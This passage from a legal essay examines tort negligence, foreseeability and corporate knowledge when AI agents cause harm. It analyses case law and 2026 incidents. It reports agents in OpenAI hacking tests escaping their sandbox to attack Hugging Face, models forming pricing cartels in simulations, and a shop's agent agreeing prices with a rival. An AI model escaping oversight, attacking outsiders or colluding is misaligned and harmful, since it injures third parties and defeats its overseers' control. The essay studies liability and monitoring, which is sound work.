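The claimant therefore has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. Each side will try to describe the harm at the level of detail that helps its case. OpenAI could say that nobody would have predicted agents searching Hugging Face for clues about a scorer that didn't exist. Hugging Face could describe the harm more generally, as hacking by agents trained to hack, and argue that this was foreseeable.

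Herbosch thinks the broader description is usually right, because a deployer knows that an agent will make errors and roughly what those errors could do. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues instead that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, which leaves a "foreseeability gap" in traditional tort law. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure.

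A description can also be too broad. If it were enough to foresee that "AI agents may cause harm", no company could ever argue that a harm was unforeseeable. A sensible description is specific enough for the company to work out what to do about the risk. OpenAI could have seen from "agents may get out of the test and attack outside computers" that it should check its sandbox. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states accused the company of failing to do that. Given the description "the agent may agree on prices with a competitor", the shop could search the agent's messages for competitors' names.

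### A banana peel on the floor

Shops have long had to look for hazards they didn't create. A customer who slips can recover damages if the shop knew about the hazard, or if the hazard had been there long enough for a reasonable shop to find it. In two Massachusetts cases from the early twentieth century, passengers slipped on banana peels at railway stations. One lost because somebody might have dropped the peel a moment earlier, while the other won because the peel she slipped on was black, flattened and gritty, so it had probably been there for some time.

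The shop's price agreement was in its message log for 20 days before the alert. If a reasonable shop would read a sample of its agent's messages every week, the law could treat this shop as having known by day 7. Customers overpaid by 14,000 in that week and by 106,000 afterward. If a monthly check would be reasonable, the shop should have known by day 30, and customers overpaid by only 60,000 after that date. How often a reasonable shop would check can therefore matter more than the date of the alert.

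A shop that keeps no inspection records can still be liable for a hazard it didn't know about. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on spilled milk and couldn't prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if the store hadn't inspected the area within a reasonable time, jurors could infer that the milk had been there long enough for the store to have found it. By analogy, a deployer that never looked at its logs shouldn't escape liability just because the claimant can't say when the coordination began.

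The comparison has two weaknesses. Anyone who walks past can see a peel, but a single line about holding at 12 may be buried among thousands of messages. Agents can also cause harm between two reasonable inspections, as OpenAI's did in July.

But OpenAI's staff had seen agents using message boards in May and June, before the one in July. New York courts hold that a shop that knows about a recurring hazard, such as a roof that leaks whenever it rains, can have notice of each new puddle. A claimant could therefore argue that OpenAI should have expected another message board when it restarted the tests on July 7.

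### A dog with a record

An owner who knows or has reason to know that her dog is unusually dangerous is generally liable for harm that results from that danger, however careful she was. "Reason to know" is narrower than "should have known": the owner must draw obvious conclusions from what she has seen or heard, but she doesn't have to investigate. A deployer that had received no reports of trouble would be less likely to be liable under this rule than under the one for shop floors.

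The dog's past behavior has to show the same kind of danger that caused the harm. An owner who has only seen a dog dig under the fence knows that it escapes but doesn't know that it bites. OpenAI's position before July was similar in one respect, since its staff had seen agents evade restrictions but apparently hadn't seen them attack an outsider. But OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, with the usual safeguards off, which makes the comparison less favorable because it is closer to letting a guard dog dig its way out during attack training.

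Whose record counts is less obvious. Courts usually don't infer that a dog is vicious from its breed, because dogs of the same breed differ. Copies of an AI model differ much less, so the cartels Opus 5 formed in the vending games are some evidence of how the copy pricing the shop's goods might behave, even if that copy has never misbehaved.

The rule also applies only to tendencies that are abnormal for that kind of animal. If every capable pricing agent colluded, collusion would be normal for agents, and a claimant would have to rely on ordinary negligence. Opus 5.5's refusals make it easier to argue that Opus 5's behavior is abnormal.

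### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

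Deployers therefore can't excuse unread logs by showing that nobody else reads them either. The ruling is also relevant to OpenAI's response to a lawsuit California filed on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company accused the state of singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could hurt OpenAI as a defense to negligence, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

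Industry practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, though not conclusive evidence. The radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and not every monitor is. OpenAI would find it hard to rely on that difference, because it already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its main training runs, much like a tug company that had put radios on some of its boats. A small shop could argue more plausibly that monitoring its agent's reasoning was impractical, but it would have no better argument for failing to search the message log for "price".

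### Is monitoring worth the cost?

Hand later proposed a formula for deciding which precautions a reasonable person would take. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. As Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes it, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

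B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Monitoring reduces risk without removing it, so the relevant P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a deployer's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. Reviewing their messages would cost 30,000 a year and cut that chance to 1%, which would reduce the expected annual loss from 50,000 to 10,000. Omitting the review is negligent because the review would cost less than the 40,000 it would save.

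A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. If an engineer also has to spend 180 hours a year checking false alerts, at 100 an hour, the total cost rises by 18,000 to 48,000. The table compares this case with two others.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining chance of loss | Expected loss saved | Is omitting it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 30,000 | 1% | 40,000 | Yes |
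| Full review with many false alerts | 48,000 | 1% | 40,000 | No |
| Full review with a weaker monitor | 30,000 | 3% | 20,000 | No |
| Reading a small sample | 5,000 | 3% | 20,000 | Yes |

A deployer that can justify skipping full review may still have to do something cheaper, such as reading a sample (last row). Full review after that would cost another 25,000 and save only another 20,000, so a reasonable company could stop at the sample.

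The formula counts losses to other people, so a shop can't leave its customers' overpayments out of the calculation.

Courts rarely have numbers this precise. Htin points out that the burden is hard to define when a person can't check what the AI is doing, and that people tend to conclude after an accident that someone should have prevented it. Human review may also reduce the risk less than a company expects. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, participants saw a robot malfunction, then all followed it toward a blocked exit in a simulated fire, ignoring a clearly marked way out.

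Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care for deployers overseeing routine, repetitive work, because people who keep dismissing warnings stop paying attention to them. This would help an engineer worn out by false alerts more than the company that sent them to her. Htin would hold a deployer negligent for relying on human oversight without designing the job so that a person could do it properly.

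### When public evidence becomes a warning

Abungu explains that courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so the date evidence became public can decide a case. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions already make such harm something a deployer "knows or ought to know". Their argument is convincing for the general risk that agents will do unauthorized things, but less so for price-fixing, which a shop owner wouldn't necessarily anticipate after reading about a hacked server.

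Whether a test counts as a warning should depend on how closely it matches the deployer's own use and on who could be expected to read it. A large retailer with an AI team should probably have known by August 2026 about Opus 5's behavior in the vending simulations. The owner of a single shop can hardly be expected to follow Andon Labs' blog. But she could be expected to read a warning in the agent's instructions. Herbosch thinks developers have a duty to tell deployers how to use an agent reliably. If the developer knew about the cartels and didn't mention them, the claim against it would be stronger than the one against her.

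Favorable test results can also help a deployer. A shop that chose Opus 5.5 because it refused to collude in four test games would have some evidence that it took care, but four games are too few to justify ignoring the agent afterward.

Htin proposes a central database of AI failures to make notice more predictable. Once a type of failure had appeared often enough, companies would have a duty to guard against it, even if they hadn't read the database. This would be fairer than expecting every company to find scattered research posts, but someone would have to decide how many reports were enough.

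On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so companies that run hacking tests did not need a database to learn of the risk. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. A developer that ran similar tests that autumn without checking that they were isolated would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

OpenAI's own earlier experience matters more than public evidence in judging what it should have known in July. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. Even if the state proves this, the number of incidents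 alone won't settle what was foreseeable. An escape that reached the internet before July would be a much clearer warning than one that happened in September or stayed inside OpenAI's network.

The lawsuit may never produce a ruling on negligence, because California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by the community. The state is seeking penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders, so it also avoids the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence.

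### What AB 316 removes

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarizes it as preventing a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a defense in itself. For example, if an agent damages a customer's computer, its deployer can't defend itself just by saying that the agent acted on its own.

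The claimant still has to prove everything else. AB 316 lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a deployer can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to cause this kind of damage. That argument may sound to a jury much like the defense the law removed. Blycha and colleagues respond well to it by pointing out that a deployer knows in advance that its agent is unpredictable. That unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so the company can't use it to deny that it foresaw any risk.

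The law is also less clear when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. AB 316 bars the companies from blaming AI autonomy, but it doesn't determine how they should share the liability. Without records of what passed between the agents, a claimant may not be able to show which one caused the harm. Srinivasan recommends requiring companies to log every handoff.

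### Should the law change?

Herbosch sees no need to overhaul negligence law for AI, since courts already deal with uncertain risks in areas such as medicine. But that argument relies partly on AI systems being limited to specific tasks, with harms that are easy to identify in advance. Herbosch concedes that this may change as agents become more autonomous. The assumption is already less reliable for agents that can send email, write code and search for ways around obstacles. For example, a shop owner may think of her agent as a pricing tool, but it can also negotiate if it has an email account.

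In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan also defends negligence as the main way for tort law to govern the developers of general-purpose models, but wants courts to extend it. Under a proposed malfunction rule, if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Hugging Face would then not have to begin by identifying which monitor or sandbox check was missing, which perhaps only OpenAI knows. Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that resembles serious human wrongdoing. That could remove the main obstacle to a claim for financial loss.

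Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement at the duty stage. Courts would accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, but juries would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate causation. Abungu argues that developers choose to build opaque and unpredictable systems because these perform better, and shouldn't benefit from that choice when someone gets hurt. Abungu also argues, much as Hand did, that a common practice can still be careless, in answer to the objection that the whole industry uses the same methods.

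The argument is persuasive for developers but much weaker for a shop that had no say in how the model works. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury claims against developers. It would not cover either main example here, because the shop isn't a developer and Hugging Face suffered no personal injury.

Yao accepts that courts can establish a duty by describing the risk in general terms, but points out that this doesn't help them divide fault between a user and a developer. The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would instead require developers to build four things into an agent's software:

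- The agent gets confirmation before any high-risk action, including one that affects third parties or has legal consequences.
- It discloses its sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice.
- It periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs, and a court may hold missing logs against whichever company controlled them.

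Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. A confirmation step would have let him refuse. With the same step, the shop's agent would have had to ask somebody before promising a rival to hold the price at 12. The shop would then either have stopped the agreement or had actual knowledge of it from the first day, and nobody would need to argue about what it should have known.

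The safeguard works only if the software classifies the promise as a high-risk action. It would do little about parallel pricing, where each price change looks routine and the agent never makes a promise.

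## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

When an engineer at the shop learns of the price agreement, the shop doesn't automatically know about it. A company can know things only through the people who work for it or, more controversially, its software. Courts use different rules to decide whose knowledge counts, and the choice of rule can change the date on which the shop "knew" by as much as 60 days.

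### What one employee knows

The usual starting point in America is agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Lawyers call the person who acts an agent and the person they act for a principal, but "representative" is clearer than "agent" when AI agents are also involved.

Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely used summary of American law, a principal generally counts as knowing what its representative knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the representative's duties. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, gives the example of a 2018 case in which homeowners hired roofers, who opened packages of shingles with the manufacturer's terms printed on the wrapping. The homeowners said they knew nothing of the terms, but a federal appeals court held them to an arbitration clause because the roofers' notice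 counted as theirs.

DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that the rule applies even if the representative never passed the information on, or the principal had asked not to hear it. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, thinks the rule removes a company's temptation to keep bad news from the employees handling the deals it affects. The rule also gives companies a reason to choose and monitor their representatives carefully.

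"Reason to know" depends on facts the agent has actually noticed. In one of DeMott's examples, an estate agent notices small piles of sawdust around a house, recognizes them as a sign of termites and doesn't check further. The seller then has reason to know about the termites too. If the agent had never inspected the house, she would have no knowledge to impute to the seller. The seller might still be liable for failing to have the house inspected, but that liability would be based on a breach of duty rather than on knowledge.

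The same analysis applies to the shop's engineer. If she read an alert that quoted the agreement, the shop knew about it from day 20, because reviewing alerts was her job. An alert that showed only unusual traffic with a rival's agent would be more like the sawdust, though such traffic has many more innocent explanations than the sawdust did. If she closed the alert unread, a claimant would have to argue that the shop had a duty to review its alerts.

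The adverse interest exception protects principals from representatives who turn against them. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes it as covering knowledge that a representative acquires while acting entirely against the principal. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, calls the exception narrow and says it generally requires the representative to "completely abandon" the principal's interests. An engineer who closes an alert because she wants to go home hasn't abandoned the shop's interests completely, but one who takes a bribe from the rival to close alerts probably has. Even in the bribery case, the shop could lose this protection if it discovered the agreement and knowingly kept the extra profit.

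### Adding up what several employees know

The question is harder when no single employee knows enough. In the 1980s, American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Thirty-one times, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the Bank of New England several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. It was guilty of a crime only if it had acted willfully, which required knowledge of the reporting rule and an intention to break it.

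The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank, although McDonough and the two former head tellers charged with him went free. Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) upheld the instruction. He reasoned that large companies divide up their work and information, and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all of it.

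The ruling is narrower than it first appears because the instruction let jurors combine employees' knowledge but not their intentions. Jurors still had to find that an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". The prosecution might also have won without combining employees' knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer".

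The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply the theory to the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment to the federal government. SAIC, a contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. It had promised that its advice would be free from conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge told jurors to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as "one collective pool of information".

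The appeals court threw out the verdict under the Act because, with that instruction, jurors could have found that SAIC knew its claims were false even if nobody there was aware of both the promise and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Such a company would be negligent at most, and the Act requires at least recklessness. The court also cited its own earlier ruling that employees' separate acts of negligence can't be combined into a wrongful corporate intent.

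The D.C. Circuit responded to the worry about divided companies by saying that if a contractor's structure kept the contractor from learning the truth, the government can try to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. This seems right where knowledge is supposed to show dishonesty, since a company that shares information badly may only be careless. But the claimant must then prove why the information wasn't shared, which is difficult for an outsider.

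### The British senior-manager rule

British criminal law traditionally found a company guilty through the guilt of someone senior enough to be called its "directing mind and will". The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that this often made large organizations hard to prosecute, because they spread decisions across several levels of management.

According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament introduced an easier test for certain economic crimes in 2023 and has now extended it to every offense. Section 250 of the new Act came into force on June 29, 2026. Under this section, an organization commits an offense if a senior manager does so while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, according to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a senior manager as anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant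 role in decisions about all or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or who actually manages them.

The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good compliance procedures. It can be liable even if it was the victim of its manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). An American principal in that position might be able to use the exception for representatives who act against its interests.

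Section 250 attributes a manager's whole offense to the company, so it provides no way to combine one manager's suspicion with the facts another knows. A company's size also still matters. The owner of a small shop who checks her own alerts is a senior manager, while an on-call engineer at a large company probably isn't. Closing the same alert could expose the small company to prosecution but not the large one.

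### What OpenAI knew when it restarted its tests

OpenAI's on-call responders knew about the agents' message board, but the company says the leaders who dealt with the outage did not. The table compares how each approach would treat OpenAI on July 7, when it restarted its hacking tests.

| Approach | What OpenAI knew on July 7 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imputation | That agents had been communicating through the server, and that someone or something had taken control of it. Whether it also knew what the two facts meant together is open to argument |
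| Collective knowledge, as in *Bank of New England* | Both facts together, as if one person had known them |
| The D.C. Circuit's approach | Only what particular individuals knew, though the failure to inform the leaders might help to prove recklessness |
| British senior-manager rule | Only a senior manager's state of mind matters. The leaders may qualify, but the on-call staff probably don't |

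Ordinary imputation would treat OpenAI as knowing what its on-call staff saw, even if they missed its significance. Whether OpenAI would also have had reason to know of the danger depends on what a reasonable responder would have inferred. These responders had seen agents use the server to get into the company's network, which looks a lot like a warning sign, though signs of hacking are normal during a hacking test.

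None of these approaches would make OpenAI aware of the attack on Hugging Face before July 20, because OpenAI doesn't report that any employee knew of it. Combining what different employees knew can't supply information that none of them had. The AI agents did have that information, however, and one of them described the attack in its reasoning while it was happening.

### Can an AI agent's notes be the company's knowledge?

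Agency law doesn't apply directly to AI agents. In a textbook, Kleinberger (2011) explains that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, even if it acts as an intermediary. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons that both sides agree to. Gabison and Xian doubt that current AI agents can agree to such a relationship.

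A court could still extend the rule by analogy, and whether it does makes a large difference to the shop. Without the extension, a company could reduce what it is held to know simply by replacing its staff with software. The same reason favors counting a notice read only by a travel agency's software as the agency's knowledge.

| Whose knowledge counts | When the shop knew | Overcharge after that date |
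|---|---|---|
| The AI agent's | From the start | 120,000 |
| The engineer's, if she read an alert quoting the agreement | Day 20 | 80,000 |
| Only the senior managers' | Day 60 | 0 |

The analogy has several weaknesses besides the lack of a person who could object. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyze AI agents but warns that incentives and monitoring might not work well for software that makes decisions people can't interpret and operates at unprecedented speed and scale. If every line an agent processed counted as the company's knowledge, a requirement to prove knowledge would exclude very little and come close to strict liability.

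Agents also believe false things, or at least write as if they do. OpenAI's agents were wrong about the scorer, and Claude was wrong that its targets were simulated. If an agent's beliefs counted as its deployer's, a company could cite the agent's mistakes in its own defense.

IMDA's working group adds that an agent's written reasoning may not match what drove its decision, which makes it harder to prove what the agent knew. Looking inside the model might give better evidence of what it represented. But a fact that researchers can recover only with a probe is even harder to treat as something the shop's staff could have known.

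Memory is another difficulty. DeMott explains that a principal isn't treated as knowing what its representative has forgotten. An AI agent may lose everything except its saved notes when a run ends, and the deployer often decides what to save. If this rule applied to software unchanged, a company could avoid being treated as knowing what its agent learned by setting the agent not to save it.

For these reasons, it seems better to treat an agent's notes as company records. They can show what a reasonable company would have found if it had looked, but they don't establish what anyone knew unless somebody had read them.

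### Two trading programs in Singapore

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to identify the state of mind behind a computer program's trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. According to IMDA, it failed to update some security credentials, which cut the exchange off from outside market prices. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

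Quoine argued that the trades shouldn't be binding because they were a mistake. The doctrine it relied on required proof that B2C2 knew about the mistake when the contracts were made, but programs had made them without anyone deciding on each trade. The majority therefore looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer when the program was written. The programmer hadn't known about the mistake, so the trades stood.

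The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen that a price 250 times the market rate could come only from a serious error. The judge considered this test workable even for "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night".

The majority's approach made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic: it always responded to the same inputs in the same way. Whoever wrote its rules had, in a sense, decided in advance what it would do. It is much harder to say who programmed the shop's agent. The developer trained the model and the shop told it to make money, but neither wrote a rule about holding the price at 12. IMDA's group points out that an AI agent may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated, and that whoever controls it might use this to disclaim liability. A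 test limited to what people knew when the program was written would also miss what they learned later, such as what the engineer read on day 20.

The dissent's test fits the shop better, since a reasonable trader who read the messages would recognize a price agreement. IMDA's group worries that this test makes outcomes less certain, because they depend on what a court considers commercially reasonable. The remedy also matters. Quoine wanted its trades undone, which would have returned both sides to where they started. It is much harsher to fine a company, or triple the damages it owes, based on what an imaginary trader would have known.

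### Treating software as part of the corporate mind

Law professor Mihailis Diamantis makes a more ambitious proposal in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020): the law should sometimes treat a corporation as knowing the information stored on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, Diamantis argues, companies could escape liability by automating work that employees used to do.

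The argument is based partly on the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory. Otto writes everything he needs to remember, such as the address of a museum, in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

If courts took that comparison seriously, how the shop used its information would matter. The agent relied on the agreement whenever it set the price, so its working memory resembles Otto's notebook, unlike an archived log that no person or program consults. This approach would attribute less knowledge to a company than treating it as knowing everything it stores.

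The comparison fails in an important respect, because Otto reads his notebook and nobody at the shop read the agent's memory. If the owner had read it, she might have ended the agreement. A supporter of the comparison could reply that corporate knowledge is a legal fiction anyway, and that the homeowners with the new roofs hadn't read anything either. But their roofers were people who could have objected to the terms, or at least warned the homeowners.

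In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) try to avoid attributing a mind to software. In their framework, three things that outsiders can observe about an AI system each stand in for a legal concept.

| What the court examines | What it stands in for | What it might find at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| How the system pursues goals | Intent | The agent proposed a price and kept to it |
| What the system predicts | Foresight | Its notes forecast that the rival would hold at 12 too |
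| How it was built to be safe | Care | It could email competitors without approval |

The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, including the developer, the shop and any other agents, to trace the harm back to human choices. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the software, so the graph would help a court decide which people or companies were to blame.

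The third row is the most useful because it reflects a person's decision about whether the agent could contact competitors without approval. The first two rows describe the software. Evidence that an agent predicted a rival's response doesn't show that the shop's owner did, and treating it as proof that she did could make her liable for a prediction she never made. It would be safer to use it as evidence of what she could have discovered.

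### What suppliers know

A company that rents an AI agent depends on suppliers that may know more about the agent than it does. Gabison and Xian distinguish model providers from agent providers, which often build their products on another company's model. The renter may therefore have no direct dealings with the company that tested the model for collusion.

Whether a supplier's knowledge counts as the shop's depends largely on whether the supplier acts on the shop's behalf and under its control. A consultant who runs the pricing agent on the shop's instructions probably meets that test. If the consultant read a warning in the developer's manual that the agent might make deals with competitors, a court could treat the shop as having been warned. A developer selling the same service to thousands of customers usually acts for itself, so its customers aren't treated as knowing its private test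 results.

Confidentiality also limits what counts as the company's knowledge. DeMott explains that a lawyer's knowledge isn't imputed to a client if revealing it would breach the lawyer's duty to another client. If a developer that serves both the shop and its rival owes the rival confidentiality, the shop shouldn't count as knowing what the rival's agent was planning, even if the developer were the shop's representative.

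Formal notices follow a stricter rule. A notice given to a representative who has authority to receive it is generally effective even if the representative never passes it on. If the shop tells customers to send legal complaints to an outside help desk, it can't usually deny having received one that the help desk lost. There is a good argument for treating a complaint sent to an AI help desk the same way, because the shop chose that channel and a customer may have no other.

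The relevant knowledge may also be split among several companies. Suppose the developer knows that its model proposes price floors in tests, the consultant knows that the shop's agent has competitors' email addresses, and the shop's owner has noticed that her price and her rival's rose on the same day. None of them knows enough to be confident that the agents are colluding.

The consultant's knowledge may count as the shop's, but the developer's probably won't. *Bank of New England* doesn't help, because its reasoning concerned the employees of a single bank. A contract could require the developer to report relevant test results to the shop. Once an employee responsible for the pricing agent had read such a report, the ordinary rule would treat the shop as knowing what was in it.

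## Do knowledge standards discourage companies from looking?

If reading a developer's warning counts as knowing its contents, a deployer has a reason not to ask for one. The same problem arises wherever liability depends on knowledge. A company gains by not looking at what its agents do if only actual knowledge makes it liable, and by storing fewer logs if every stored log counts as knowledge.

### What it costs to look

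The deployer in the earlier negligence example had a 5% chance each year of causing others a loss of 1,000,000. Reviewing its agents' messages would cost 30,000 and cut that chance to 1%. Suppose no cheaper precaution is available and victims always recover their losses when the law allows it. The table shows what the deployer should expect to pay each year.

| Rule | Without review | With review | Cheaper for the company |
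|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only with actual knowledge | 0 | 30,000 to 40,000 | Not looking |
| Liable if it should have known | 50,000 | 30,000 | Looking |
| Strict liability | 50,000 | 40,000 | Looking |

Under the first rule, a company that never reads the messages pays nothing. If it reads them, it pays for the review and possibly for harm that its staff notice but fail to stop. By not looking, it saves at least 30,000 a year and costs other people an extra 40,000.

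A constructive standard makes reviewing the cheaper choice. Skipping the review is negligent, so the company pays for the harm that follows, but it doesn't pay for harm that remains after a careful review. This works only if victims can usually prove their case. If they recover less than 60% of the time, not looking costs the company under 30,000 a year and becomes cheaper again. Recovery could be that rare here, because the shop's customers each overpaid by 2 per unit and may never find out why.

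IMDA's working group heard the objection that strict liability treats companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as those that didn't. In the table, both kinds of company pay for the harm they cause, but the one that looks causes less of it and spends 10,000 a year less overall, which partly answers the objection.

Companies also have their own reasons to look, but these are weaker when an agent's misconduct is profitable. If the shop had read the log on the first day and gone back to charging 10, it would have given up the 2,000 a day it was overcharging.

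### Storing less

A rule that treated a company as knowing everything in its logs would catch companies that don't read them, but it would also punish companies for keeping logs. A company that stored messages for a year would be treated as knowing far more than one that erased them every night, even if nobody at either company had read them. The rule would therefore encourage companies to erase evidence that customers need in court, which is another reason not to treat logs as proof of what a company knew.

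Existing law limits deletion, but mostly after trouble has started. In early August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to keep all material relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). American companies must generally preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable to it. These limits don't affect a company that has erased its logs every night since it first used an agent, unless it already expects a claim. Willful blindness applies to such a company only if someone there strongly suspected harm.

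### Prodigy's moderators

Online platforms faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991, a federal court in New York compared CompuServe, an early online service, to a library. CompuServe had hosted a newsletter without reviewing it, and the court held that the company could be liable for defamatory statements in the newsletter only if it knew or had reason to know of them.

Its competitor Prodigy advertised a family-oriented service. Software screened messages for offensive language, and volunteer board leaders could delete messages that broke the rules. After a message on its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and could therefore be liable for messages that nobody there had read. The judge wrote that Prodigy's choice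 to control content had "opened it up to a greater liability" than CompuServe's.

Prodigy argued that nobody could manually review 60,000 messages a day, but it lost because it had chosen to review some of them. The judge also rejected the concern that other services would now stop moderating, reasoning that customers would pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra liability. That reasoning is less convincing for AI agents, because a shop's customers can't see whether it monitors its pricing agent and so are unlikely to pay more if it does.

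Congress took the fear more seriously and, less than nine months after the ruling, enacted Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The law's aims, as listed in the text on GovInfo, include "to remove disincentives" for using filtering technology. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) discusses the Prodigy case as part of the law's history. Congress acted so quickly that nobody found out whether platforms would have stopped moderating. So although the episode is good evidence that legislators believed in the incentive problem, it does little to establish how large the problem was.

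The immunity also proved very broad. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protected a platform even after a victim had complained about a post. A platform that ignores complaints therefore has the same protection as one that investigates them. A similar immunity for deployers would leave third parties with the losses. It would also be harder to justify, because a platform hosts strangers' messages, whereas a deployer chooses its agent and gives it a goal.

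The law could instead require companies to earn immunity. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes a California bill, SB 813, that would give developers a defense to claims for injury or property damage if they passed an audit by a private organization. Haykel objects that these organizations would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient. Audits could also become outdated within weeks, and the riskiest developers could decline to take part.

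### Rules that reward looking

Five other kinds of law give companies some reason to look. The table uses a leading example of each.

| Law | What the company must do | What it gains by looking | How it could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | Monitor high-risk systems, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep logs for at least six months | It avoids a breach and can stop harm early | Store logs that nobody opens |
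| Directors' oversight duties in Delaware | The board must try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to warnings | Its directors avoid personal liability | Record a five-minute AI update in the minutes of every meeting |
| UK offense of failing to prevent fraud | Have reasonable procedures if it wants a defense | It can be acquitted even though fraud took place | Buy a standard policy and a training video |
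| Leniency for cartels | Report first, stop taking part and cooperate | It avoids fines and may owe lower damages | Set up a hotline but never search for cartels |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them | Very little | Interpret "critical" narrowly |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act counters the temptation to store less by setting a minimum period for which deployers must keep the logs under their control. But it applies only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and not to ordinary retail pricing. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Deployers must monitor a system according to its provider's instructions, so if the instructions don't mention contact with competitors'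 agents, a deployer could comply without ever checking for it.

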